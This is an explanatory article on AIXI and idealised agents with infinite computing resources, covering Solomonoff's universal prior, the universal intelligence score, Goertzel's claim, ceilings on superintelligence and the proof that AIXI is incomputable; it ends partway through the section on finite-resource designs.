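# Minds with infinite resources as benchmarks in the theory of general intelligence

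## What is meant by a mind with infinite resources

A mind with infinite resources is an imagined agent with unlimited time and memory for thinking. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It plans to maximise its expected reward, taking every computable world into account. Nobody can build AIXI, but researchers study agents of this kind because ignoring the limits of hardware speed and size lets them define the best possible behaviour exactly and prove theorems about it. They also call these agents "unbounded" or "universal". Every animal, person and working computer program is a bounded agent, meaning one that has to act with limited time and memory.

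### Agents, environments and policies

An agent is anything that receives observations and produces actions, and its environment is whatever responds to those actions. For a chess program, the environment is the opponent and the board. In *Supermachines and Superminds* (2003), the philosopher Eric Steinhart describes this exchange as a cycle. The environment sends an event to the agent, the agent changes its internal state and sends an event back, the environment does the same, and so on until one of them stops.

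With each observation, the environment also returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In chess it could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, treats the reward as partial information about the task. The agent starts without knowing what earns reward and has to find out.

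A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of observations and actions. Steinhart's example of a simple machine is a soda dispenser that takes nickels and dimes and sells sodas for ten cents. After one nickel it does nothing, after two nickels it releases a soda, and after a nickel and then a dime it releases a soda and a nickel in change. Customers can keep coming forever, so a table listing the right response to every history would be infinite. Yet the machine needs only two internal states, "nothing paid" and "five cents paid", and a few instructions for moving between them. Those instructions are a program, a finite text that produces the right action for any history.

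Some policies have no program. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can in principle list them all, and with them every policy that a program produces. If the agent has at least two actions to choose from, one can define a policy whose action differs from that of the first listed policy after the first possible history, from that of the second after the second history, and so on. This policy differs from every policy on the list, so no program produces it. AIXI's policy also has no program, so a faster computer would not help anyone build it.

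### What a computer can and cannot work out

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time. A universal Turing machine can run any program supplied as part of its input. An ordinary laptop comes close, since it can run both chess and accounting programs, but its memory can fill up.

Something is computable if a program can work it out and then stop. For example, a program can work out whether 91 is prime by trying possible divisors, finding that 7 times 13 is 91, and stopping with the answer "no". The best-known uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single program can do this correctly for all programs.

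Limit-computable problems lie between these two cases. A problem is limit-computable if a program can give a series of answers that eventually settle on the right one, without any sign that they have settled. The halting problem is an example. A program can start with the answer "never stops", run the program in question, and change the answer to "stops" if that program does. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But suppose the program in question stops only if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture holds that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, "never stops" is right from the beginning, but running the program will never confirm it.

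### Infinite, huge and affordable resources

A Turing machine has no limit on its time or tape, but any calculation it finishes uses only a finite amount of each. So "unlimited computing power" can mean either as much finite power as a problem needs or an actual infinity of steps. Resources that someone can pay for are a third class.

A question requires infinite resources when no finite computer, however large, can answer it. Arbital's *Hypercomputer*, an article in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, uses the name "hypercomputer" for an imaginary machine that could answer such a question. One example is a device that solves the halting problem for ordinary programs. It could not solve the halting problem for programs that can consult it. That would take a stronger device, which would in turn be unable to solve the halting problem for programs that can consult the stronger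 device. Infinite computing power therefore comes in levels, and a mind at one of these levels would still face questions it could not answer. The article lists AIXI among the programs that would need a hypercomputer, and says it is exceptionally unlikely that the physical universe contains one.

Most authors who grant an agent infinite computing power do not describe the hardware. Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, does. His accelerating Turing machine takes half a second over its first step, a quarter of a second over the next, and half as long again over each one after that. The times add up as

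1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1,

so after one second the machine has performed infinitely many operations. The cells of its tape shrink in the same proportion, which lets infinitely many of them fit into a finite length. Such a machine could check every even number against Goldbach's conjecture in one second. It could also solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines, a result that Steinhart credits to the philosopher Jack Copeland. The method is the one above: mark a cell if the program stops, and look at the cell when the second is up. In other words, the accelerating machine waits out the infinite series of answers and reads off the one on which they settled.

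Saying that a machine performs infinitely many steps does not by itself define what it does, because the contents of its tape may not settle. Steinhart describes a machine that marks a cell, erases the mark, marks the cell again, and so on without end. Its instructions do not determine whether the cell is marked at the one-second point. He stipulates that if the tape does not converge, it ends up blank. This is consistent, but it is a convention that he adds to the machine's rules.

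Huge but finite resources differ from infinite ones, at least in theory. *Unphysically large finite computer* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a rough estimate that clever engineering might get 10^100 computations (a googol) out of this universe. Getting 10^(10^100) would require outrunning proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. There are nearly a googol different programs that are 332 bits long, which is about forty characters of plain text. A design that tests every program up to some length, as AIXItl (the finite variant of AIXI) does, would therefore run out of computations before it reached programs as long as an ordinary sentence.

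Yudkowsky notes that, for practical purposes, a computation of that size is as unavailable as an infinite one. He still sees a point in distinguishing the two, because infinite cases have mathematical pitfalls, such as the endlessly flickering cell, and showing that a vast finite computer would be enough can be an improvement.

Another class is the computing power that someone can afford, which grows every year. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power, but warn that all three factors are uncertain. In a more cautious case, they assume that the cost of a fixed piece of work falls fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and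 just under $1,000 in ten.

As computing power grows, some computations that were too large become feasible, but this progress is small on the scale that matters here. Another ten years of tenfold annual growth would add ten zeros to the amount of computing available, whereas 10^(10^100) has a googol zeros. No amount of growth turns huge resources into infinite ones, because a finite computer cannot solve the halting problem, however large it is.

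### What the idealisation leaves in place

An agent with unlimited time and memory can still be limited in other ways. It may start with no knowledge of its environment, observe only part of it, and have only a few actions to choose from, such as the legal moves in a chess game. In the usual formal set-up, no time passes in the environment while the agent computes its next action, however long that takes.

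An agent with infinite resources needs enormous powers of calculation but, unlike Laplace's demon, does not need complete knowledge. The demon, as later writers named it, is a mind that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. It knows every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and it can calculate what follows, so nothing in the past or future is uncertain to it. AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it treats all computable environments as hypotheses, gives the simpler ones more weight, and revises the weights as observations come in. It also has to explore, which the demon would never need to do.

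A combination lock shows the difference between unlimited thought and unlimited knowledge. Suppose the lock has 1,000 possible codes, and the agent knows only that someone picked the code at random. With unlimited thought, the agent can work out that every code is equally likely and that it should never try the same one twice, but it can't work out the code. On average it needs about 500 attempts, the same as a person who keeps a list of the codes already tried. Laplace's demon knows the position of every part inside the lock, so it opens the lock at the first attempt.

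In chess, by contrast, both players know the rules and can see the whole board, so only limited calculation keeps them from perfect play. An agent with infinite resources would not have that limit. How much infinite computing power helps therefore depends on whether a problem is hard because it takes too much computation or because facts are missing. Most problems outside games are hard for both reasons.

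Some writers blur this distinction by using "unbounded agent" for agents that know their environment perfectly or can simulate all of it. That is a separate and much stronger idealisation.

### Goertzel's claim

In November 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) wrote to a mailing list for people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He said that a general problem of intelligence exists, and that it is "an unsolvable problem unless one has infinite computational resources". Another member, James Rogers, asked what infinite resources had to do with it.

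Goertzel began his answer by supposing that intelligence means maximising some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. He chose the achievement of complex goals in complex environments, but thought the argument works for many other quantities. Hutter's AIXI then shows that a solution exists, given infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. AIXItl uses finite resources, but needs too many of them to be useful in practice. On this account, the remaining problem is efficiency, and Goertzel described his own work as trying to get a reasonable degree of intelligence out of a reasonable amount of space and time.

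Rogers also objected that a well-designed system can adapt and become highly tuned to the kinds of problem it regularly meets, as people do. Goertzel agreed but did not think this affected his point. He argued that any finite system can solve only a zero share of all the problems mathematics can formulate. Even among the problems that could arise within the universe, he added, a system much smaller than the universe can solve only a very small share.

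A system can be useful even if it can solve only a zero share of all possible problems. A pocket calculator can do a zero share of all possible additions, because it runs out of digits, but it is still a good calculator. Whether the missing cases matter depends on which problems the system will face, and the mathematics does not determine that. Goertzel's claim is sound if "general" means "for every possible problem", but it does not follow that a finite system must fall short in any way its users would notice.

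Goertzel acknowledged other limits to his argument. It will not convince anyone who rejects its starting definition of intelligence. It also leaves open the possibility that AGI could run on ordinary computers in principle but would need more resources than any physically possible computer could provide, though he strongly doubted this. Members of the list already disagreed about how many resources AGI would need. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a selection from the discussion on Hutter's website, includes a message from someone who accepted that the need for resources grows exponentially but estimated that the exponent could be small enough for human-level AGI on silicon.

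### The question about minds that cannot exist

"Infinite-resources mind" is a description and does not appear to be an established term. Goertzel writes of infinite computational resources, Steinhart of infinite machines and superminds, and Genewein and colleagues of "Universal AI". The names differ partly because these writers use the idea for different purposes.

Steinhart holds that infinite machines deserve study as "upper bounds on finite machines", whether or not the universe contains any. Genewein and colleagues similarly use AIXI as the top of a scale on which real systems rank lower. Arbital's *AIXI* compares the agent to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, an unrealistic object that students must be able to picture before moving on to anything more complicated. On that view, the ideal tests whether anyone understands the problem at all. Others reject the whole approach,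 arguing that if intelligence consists in coping with too little time and memory, an agent with plenty of both is no guide to it, and studying one is a distraction. The three camps can agree on every theorem about AIXI and still disagree about what people can learn about real minds from one that cannot exist.

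## AIXI and the case for an upper limit of intelligence

The case for treating AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence rests on how Hutter built it from two earlier theories, one of prediction and one of decision. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out how to predict data from an unknown source. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to the 1940s and 1950s, gives the best actions for an agent that already knows how likely each result is. Hutter used Solomonoff's predictions to supply those probabilities. The name "AIXI" is "AI" followed by the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the predictions.

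### Solomonoff's universal prior

An agent needs starting probabilities, called a prior, before it has seen anything, because evidence can only raise or lower probabilities it already has. In 1964, Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every situation. It quantifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the principle with a typical intelligence test question: what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8? Most people answer 10, because the kth number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and its fifth number is 58. Both rules fit the four numbers, so anyone who answers 10 is relying on a preference for the simpler rule.

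Solomonoff measured simplicity by the length of computer programs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines the prior with a thought experiment. Take a universal Turing machine and feed it random bits by flipping a fair coin. The universal prior of a string x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

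Here ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. The coin produces any particular 3-bit program with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, and any particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024.

Fair coin flips would produce a string of one million ones with probability 2^(−1,000,000). But a program that prints 1 a million times is short. If it takes 100 bits, the string's universal prior is at least 2^(−100), which is far larger. An irregular string of the same length has no such lower bound, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. The length of the shortest program for x is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), so the universal prior ξ(x) is always at least 2^(−K(x)). Program lengths depend somewhat on the choice of universal machine, a complication covered in a later section.

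When observations arrive, the predictor discards every program whose output disagrees with them. The remaining programs keep their relative weights and together give the probability of the next observation. Suppose the program for the long formula above is 20 bits longer than the program for 2k. It then has about a millionth of the shorter program's weight, both before and after the first four numbers, because both programs predicted all four. If the fifth number is 58, the predictor discards the program for 2k and keeps the one for the long formula. It can recover because the prior gives some weight to every computable sequence.

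### A limit on prediction error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that a predictor using this prior makes only a limited amount of error, however long it runs. In the simplest case, the source is a program that prints a fixed sequence of bits. If the shortest program that prints the sequence is 1,000 bits long, the prior gives the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−1,000). Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of one half, the probability it has given to the sequence so far halves. That probability starts at 1 and can't fall below 2^(−1,000), so this can happen at most 1,000 times. Smaller errors reduce the probability by less, but they count towards the same limit.

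The general result also covers sources that involve chance. Let μ (mu) stand for the true probabilities, and K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that computes them. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability that the next bit is 0, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over infinitely many steps, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

give or take a constant that is the same for every source. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so if K(μ) is 1,000 bits the limit is about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the predictor could make about 1,400 errors of that size, or about 35,000 errors of 0.1. Infinitely many errors can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. In the long run, then, the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones.

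The proof assumes only that some program can compute the true probabilities. The predictor does not need to know that program or its length. However, the bound does not determine when the errors will occur. A source might follow a simple pattern for a million steps and then change, and the predictor would then make some of the errors the bound allows.

Hutter gives a related bound on the number of wrong predictions. Suppose the source is partly random, and a predictor using the true probabilities still makes a million mistakes. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the universal predictor makes at most about 54,000 more. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if the computation required is ignored.

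### From prediction to action

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so AIXI treats each possible environment as a program that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

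| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k | the current step |
| m | the last step of the agent's life |
| aₖ | the action at step k |
| oₖ, rₖ | the observation and the reward that follow that action |
| max(aₘ) | the highest value that any action at step m can give |
| arg max(aₖ) | the action that gives the highest value, rather than the value itself |
| Σ(oₖrₖ) | a sum over every observation and reward that could follow |
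| q | a program for a possible environment |
| ℓ(q) | the length of that program in bits |
| U | the universal Turing machine that runs the program on the agent's actions |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would produce one complete life, meaning a series of actions, observations and rewards up to step m. The life includes the past, so AIXI learns by excluding any program whose output doesn't match what it has already seen. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of that life.

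The alternating max and Σ signs represent planning backwards from the last step, m. By then the agent will have seen everything that happened earlier, and it will choose the action with the highest average reward. Since it can work out that choice now for every possible history, it can also work out the best action at step m − 1, then at step m − 2, and so on back to the present. A chess program searches ahead in much the same way, but it assumes its opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program, while AIXI averages over all the replies the environment might give.

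With two actions and two possible replies, each step can go four ways, and twenty steps can go about a trillion ways. AIXI considers every possible sequence over its remaining steps. This part of the computation is finite, but AIXI also sums over infinitely many programs, and no program can compute that sum exactly.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a shorter definition of the same agent. AIXI is the policy that does best in a "mixture" environment, which is the average of all possible environments, each weighted by its prior.

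Hutter calls the theory complete because it leaves so few choices open. Bayesian statistics, by comparison, provides a rule for revising a prior but not for choosing one. To specify AIXI fully, one still has to choose a universal machine, the sets of possible actions and observations, and the length of the agent's life. The agent's lifespan can change its behaviour considerably. Genewein and colleagues point out that their framework has no uniquely correct way to weigh early rewards against late ones when a task has no fixed end.

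The agent can have a goal other than reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a continuous utility function, which assigns a value to each possible history. Continuity roughly means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the value. Without it, a best policy may not exist. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at the first step is worth 1/2, at the second 2/3, at the third 3/4, and so on, and never pressing it is worth nothing. Waiting one more step before pressing is always better, but waiting forever is worst, so no agent is the best one for this goal, even with infinite computing power.

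### Two levers

A small example shows how the formula makes AIXI explore. Suppose there are only two possible environments, A and B, with programs of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing both by their total gives 0.8 and 0.2 and does not change which action is best. At each step the agent pulls one of two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 1, and the right lever gives 0 in A and 3 in B.

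If one step remains, left pays 1. Right pays an average of

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6,

so AIXI pulls left.

Now suppose three steps remain. Pulling left every time earns 3. If the agent starts with right, the payment tells it which environment it is in. In A it gets 0, switches to left and earns 1 twice, for a total of 2. In B it gets 3 and stays with right, for a total of 9. The average is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4,

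so AIXI tries right first. Starting with left and trying right at the second step averages only 3, because there is less time left to use what the agent learns.

By pulling the right lever first, the agent gives up a reward of 1 for an expected 0.6, an average loss of 0.4. The information it gains raises the expected total from the other two pulls from 2 to 2.8. With only two steps remaining, the loss and gain are equal, and both plans are worth 2. With three or more, exploring gives a higher expected total.

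Programmers often get a learning system to explore by giving it extra reward for seeing anything new. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI doesn't need this bonus, because useful information already increases the reward it expects. It also forgoes information when seeking it would lower that expected reward. If B's program had 6 bits instead of 5, B's weight would be 1/9, and trying right first would yield an average reward of about 2.8 over three steps. AIXI would then pull left all three times. If the true environment were B, AIXI would receive a total reward of 3 instead of a possible 9, without ever discovering the difference.

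The real AIXI considers infinitely many environments. In some of them, the levers swap payments after a hundred pulls, so a single pull never fully reveals which environment AIXI is in.

### The universal intelligence score

Hutter and Shane Legg turned this kind of average into a measure of intelligence. They began with an informal definition drawn from many earlier ones: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

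Reward stands in for goals, so an agent achieves more of its goal in an environment if it can expect a higher total reward there. But which of two agents is ahead can depend on when their rewards are totalled. In Legg and Hutter's example, the first agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step. The second explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. A discount rate would settle how much the later rewards count, but someone would have to choose it. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The timescale then depends on how each environment spreads out its rewards.

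The range of environments consists of all the computable ones. A wider class would include environments that no computer could run as a test, and most of those would have hardly any structure to learn. A computable environment can involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter use Solomonoff's weights, which favour agents that apply Occam's razor well. The universal intelligence score of an agent π is

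Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. Υ is the Greek capital upsilon.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" checks its intelligence score by ranking several agents. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, also scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards scores higher than both. Remembering earlier steps and planning ahead each raise the score further.

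Legg and Hutter illustrate planning with a playground slide. Each step spent resting at the bottom gives a sixteenth of the reward for sliding down, but the agent has to climb before it can slide, and climbing gives no reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead will rest at the bottom, while one that looks two steps ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would rank, and they consider it possible that people would score no higher than some learning algorithms, since human brains are specialised for human senses.

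AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. The score is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more, and AIXI is the policy that maximises this average, given the same weights and the same treatment of time. Legg and Hutter openly say that they derived the score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's first place is therefore no evidence that the score measures intelligence. Support for that claim has to come from the argument that led from the informal definition of intelligence to the formula.

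### What AIXI is best at, and what it is not

Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Another agent can still earn more than AIXI in a particular environment. The two-lever example illustrates this over three pulls.

| Policy | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull left | 3 | 3 | 3 |
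| Always pull right | 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| AIXI: try right, then choose | 2 | 9 | 3.4 |
| An agent that already knows the environment | 3 | 9 | 4.2 |

In A, an agent that always pulls left earns 3, more than AIXI, because it never uses a pull to explore. The last row shows what an agent with full knowledge would get. The gap between 4.2 and 3.4 comes from lack of knowledge, and unlimited thinking does not remove it.

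Hutter describes a pair of environments in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one environment leads to hell in the other. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it acts, so whatever it does first leads to hell in one of them. No agent can therefore come close to the best possible reward in every environment.

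Another of his examples resembles the combination lock. One action out of a great many is correct, and the agent gets no hints, so in the worst case it tries all the wrong ones first. If describing the correct action takes 1,000 bits, there are roughly 2^1,000 possibilities, a number with 302 digits. A predictor facing a source of the same complexity has a total squared error of at most about 347. The predictor does better because it sees the right answer after every guess, whereas the agent learns only that it was wrong. For this reason, Hutter found no useful general limit on an agent's losses that depends only on the complexity of its environment.

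Legg and Hutter accept that a more intelligent agent can do worse than a less intelligent one. In their example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers "yes" gets the note. After a dozen rounds, "yes" is clearly the sensible answer, but the man plans to shoot anybody who gives it in the thirteenth. A player who was too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour the player who chose sensibly on the evidence, even though that player dies. By that standard, losing to the stubborn agent in A does not count against AIXI.

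Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak property. In the table, the policy of always pulling left is also Pareto optimal, because no other policy without inside knowledge earns 3 in A. Always pulling right is not Pareto optimal, because AIXI matches it in B and beats it in A.

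In 2003 Hutter expected, and hoped to prove, that AIXI would learn to act optimally in the long run in every relevant environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that this hope failed because, with some choices of prior, AIXI never learns to act optimally in its true environment. Legg and Hutter had written that AIXI reaches optimal performance wherever a general agent can, but in a later summary Hutter claims this only for a variant of AIXI.

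One of Hutter's suggestions was to treat AIXI as optimal by construction. Statisticians do this with simpler problems, such as choosing between slot machines whose odds are unknown. They assume a prior over the odds, work out the strategy with the highest expected winnings, and generally regard that strategy as optimal. The approach is reasonable, but it makes AIXI only as good as its prior. Someone who doubts that simple environments deserve more weight has no reason to accept AIXI as the best agent.

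### The case for a formal definition

If AIXI ranks first by definition, its supporters need a reason to adopt that definition. Hutter argues that AI research lacked an agreed definition of intelligence, which led to circular arguments and slowed progress. With a formal measure, researchers could compare approaches and judge how far the field had come. He points to earlier concepts, such as energy, temperature and infinity, that became far more useful once they had exact definitions.

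A common objection is that intelligence is too complicated for one line of mathematics. Hutter replies that short rules can have very complicated results. Repeating the rule z → z² + c, for example, produces endlessly detailed fractals. This answers the objection, but it gives no reason to think that AIXI's one-line definition is the right one.

Hutter goes through the abilities that people associate with intelligence. Planning, learning and memory are already in AIXI's formula. Others, such as creativity and logical reasoning, would have to develop because they help the agent earn reward. AIXI has no built-in rules of deduction, for example, so it would have to discover logic as a useful habit. Hutter acknowledges that researchers have yet to address most of these claims. The claims about emergent abilities are plausible if reward depends on the ability in question, since an agent that lacked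 it would miss reward that another policy could get.

The score also can't be computed, which is a practical defect. Legg and Hutter respond by comparing intelligence to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. But if "random" meant "passes these tests", someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that a definition should capture the concept as cleanly as possible, and that tests can then approximate it.

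The argument applies well to intelligence tests, which people can train for. It also explains the desire for an absolute scale. An IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. Such a relative scale would keep shifting if the population included machines that differed enormously from one another and improved every year.

Several definitions of intelligence mention limited time or knowledge, but the score includes neither. Legg and Hutter consider such additions either unnecessary or wrong. If every real mind has limited resources anyway, mentioning this in a definition adds nothing. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter add that a rat with human-level abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. They agree that efficiency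 matters, but treat it as a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computing. The score does tend to favor agents that learn from fewer observations, because they usually collect more reward.

### Whether intelligence has a maximum

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter considered what the theory implies for ever more capable machines. His simplest case is a world that contains only games of tic-tac-toe. A perfect strategy exists and is easy to find, and nobody can play more intelligently than that. Computers in such a world could become a billion times faster without playing any better.

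In theory, chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end. That search is far too large to carry out, so players can only get closer to perfect play. Hutter thinks there might be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. He suggests that the real world may be like chess, with AIXI as the perfect player. Since AIXI is not computable, real agents could keep approaching its score without reaching it.

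A maximum score does not show that there is little room for improvement. Suppose perfect chess play has intelligence I = 1. Hutter notes that one could also measure players by 1/(1 − I). A player at 0.9 then scores 10, a player at 0.99 scores 100, and perfect play scores infinity. Both scales rank the players in the same order. He finds the original scale more natural, because a player at 0.501 seems only slightly more intelligent than one at 0.5, but he admits that such arguments are hard to make rigorous. The upper limit on Υ comes partly from a similar choice, because Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment at 1, which keeps every agent's score finite.

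The importance of the limit depends on how far below it humans are and how much small differences in score affect outcomes. If humans are far below it, a machine could become incomprehensibly more intelligent than any person and still be below AIXI. If humans are already close, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but still understandable to them. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum, though he says he cannot rule it out. Even a tiny advantage might decide which agents survive or gain power. He compares this to a runner winning a race by a fraction of a second, but calls the analogy weak.

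*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence from other limits that could stop a machine's growth. Growth might level off well below the ability of an optimal reasoner, and its speed may also be limited. Even if a highest possible mind exists, growth could therefore stop early or continue for a very long time.

### A ceiling for superintelligence

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* applies the idea of an upper limit to machines that people may actually build. Legg and Hutter are both authors, so the report continues their argument and is not independent confirmation of it. The report defines AGI as a system about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of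 well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Nobody can study an ASI yet. Researchers can extrapolate from today's systems, but an ASI might work quite differently. Genewein and colleagues therefore also reason from AIXI, the theoretical upper limit. They place AGI, ASI and AIXI on one continuous scale, the universal intelligence score, and use mathematical proofs about AIXI to identify what no system can do.

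The most useful limit of this kind concerns learning from data. Averaged over all computable environments, no prediction method has a lower total error than Solomonoff's. More computing power can bring a system's error closer to that minimum but not below it. A superintelligence trying to open the combination lock, for example, would need as many attempts on average as a careful person, unless it found another source of information, such as the sound of the mechanism. Limits like this are a good reason to doubt stories in which a sufficiently intelligent machine deduces facts about which it has no evidence.

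Comparing AIXI with real systems needs some care, because AIXI is a learning method that begins with no experience, whereas a finished language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text. Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison would either test AIXI against the model's training method or give AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialised system might do better on a particular set of tests. AIXI is certain to come out ahead only eventually, as the range of tasks broadens.

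This makes AIXI less useful as an upper limit for anyone interested in one world rather than all of them. In lever world A, AIXI earns 2 and the stubborn agent earns 3, so an agent can earn more than AIXI in a particular world. The agent that would earn the maximum there is one that already knows how that world works. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. Researchers could restrict the set of worlds, but they would need strong assumptions about which ones to leave out.

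For the ceiling to apply to our world, a Turing machine must also be able to simulate the world's physical processes. Most researchers accept that it can, though the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can reproduce. If he is right, the real world is not among the environments AIXI averages over.

Physical limits probably put the highest achievable intelligence well below AIXI. Signals cannot travel faster than light, computation uses energy, and an experiment on a living organism takes as long as the organism takes to respond. AIXI's definition places no such limits on its own computation. Genewein and colleagues list many of these limits and conclude that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. But they say it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing or simulating a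 full human brain, is possible.

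## Designs that need huge but finite resources

No computer with finite memory and running time could finish AIXI's calculation, even if physics placed no limit on its size or speed. Some other general designs, including Levin search, AIXItl and the Gödel machine, do finish each calculation, although the computer they need may be too large to fit in the universe.

### Why AIXI's calculation never finishes

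To choose an action, AIXI needs the total weight of all the programs that fit its observations. A computer can approach that total from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's weight when its output matches the observations. But at any moment some programs are still running and have not yet printed enough to compare. Because of the halting problem, no general method can determine which of them ever will, so the computer can never calculate how much weight is missing.

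Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can compute AIXI, whichever universal Turing machine one chooses. They assume, for contradiction, that such a program exists, and use it to build an environment that runs the program alongside the agent. The environment gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the program would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first does something else.

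If AIXI were computable, the trap would be too, so AIXI would give it some weight, say a millionth. Inside the trap, AIXI earns nothing and its predictions become accurate, so the reward it expects from following its program falls towards zero and eventually drops below a millionth of the full reward. The expected reward for doing something else stays at least a millionth of the full reward, because the trap still fits everything AIXI has seen. AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, so it would have to depart from its own program, which is a contradiction, so the program cannot exist.

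An agent with a fixed lifetime of, say, twenty steps has only finitely many possible histories, so its best policy is a finite table, and some program contains that table. The result is only that no program can compute the right table for every lifetime it is given as input.

Leike and Hutter also measured how far AIXI is from being computable. They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, meaning that some program's successive answers eventually settle on the right one. Otherwise, they say, the ideal would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an endless life, is not limit-computable.

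Ties are one obstacle. Improving estimates will eventually separate two actions worth 0.5 and 0.5001, but if both are worth exactly 0.5, the estimates may swap places forever, changing the program's answer each time, even though either action will do. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any policy whose value is within a small margin of the best. The margin can shrink over time, so the agent loses little.

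The other obstacle is that some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing observations at some point, which means the environment ends. When the agent's lifetime is infinite, the original formula counts only the rewards in histories that go on forever. In Leike and Hutter's example, the first action gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. The second gives a tiny reward, and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original formula selects the second action. Leike and Hutter rewrote the formula to count every reward the agent receives, which makes the agent choose the first action and also lowers the degree of incomputability.

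| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Limited lifetime | At most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable |
| Endless life, original formula | At most two levels above | At most one level above |
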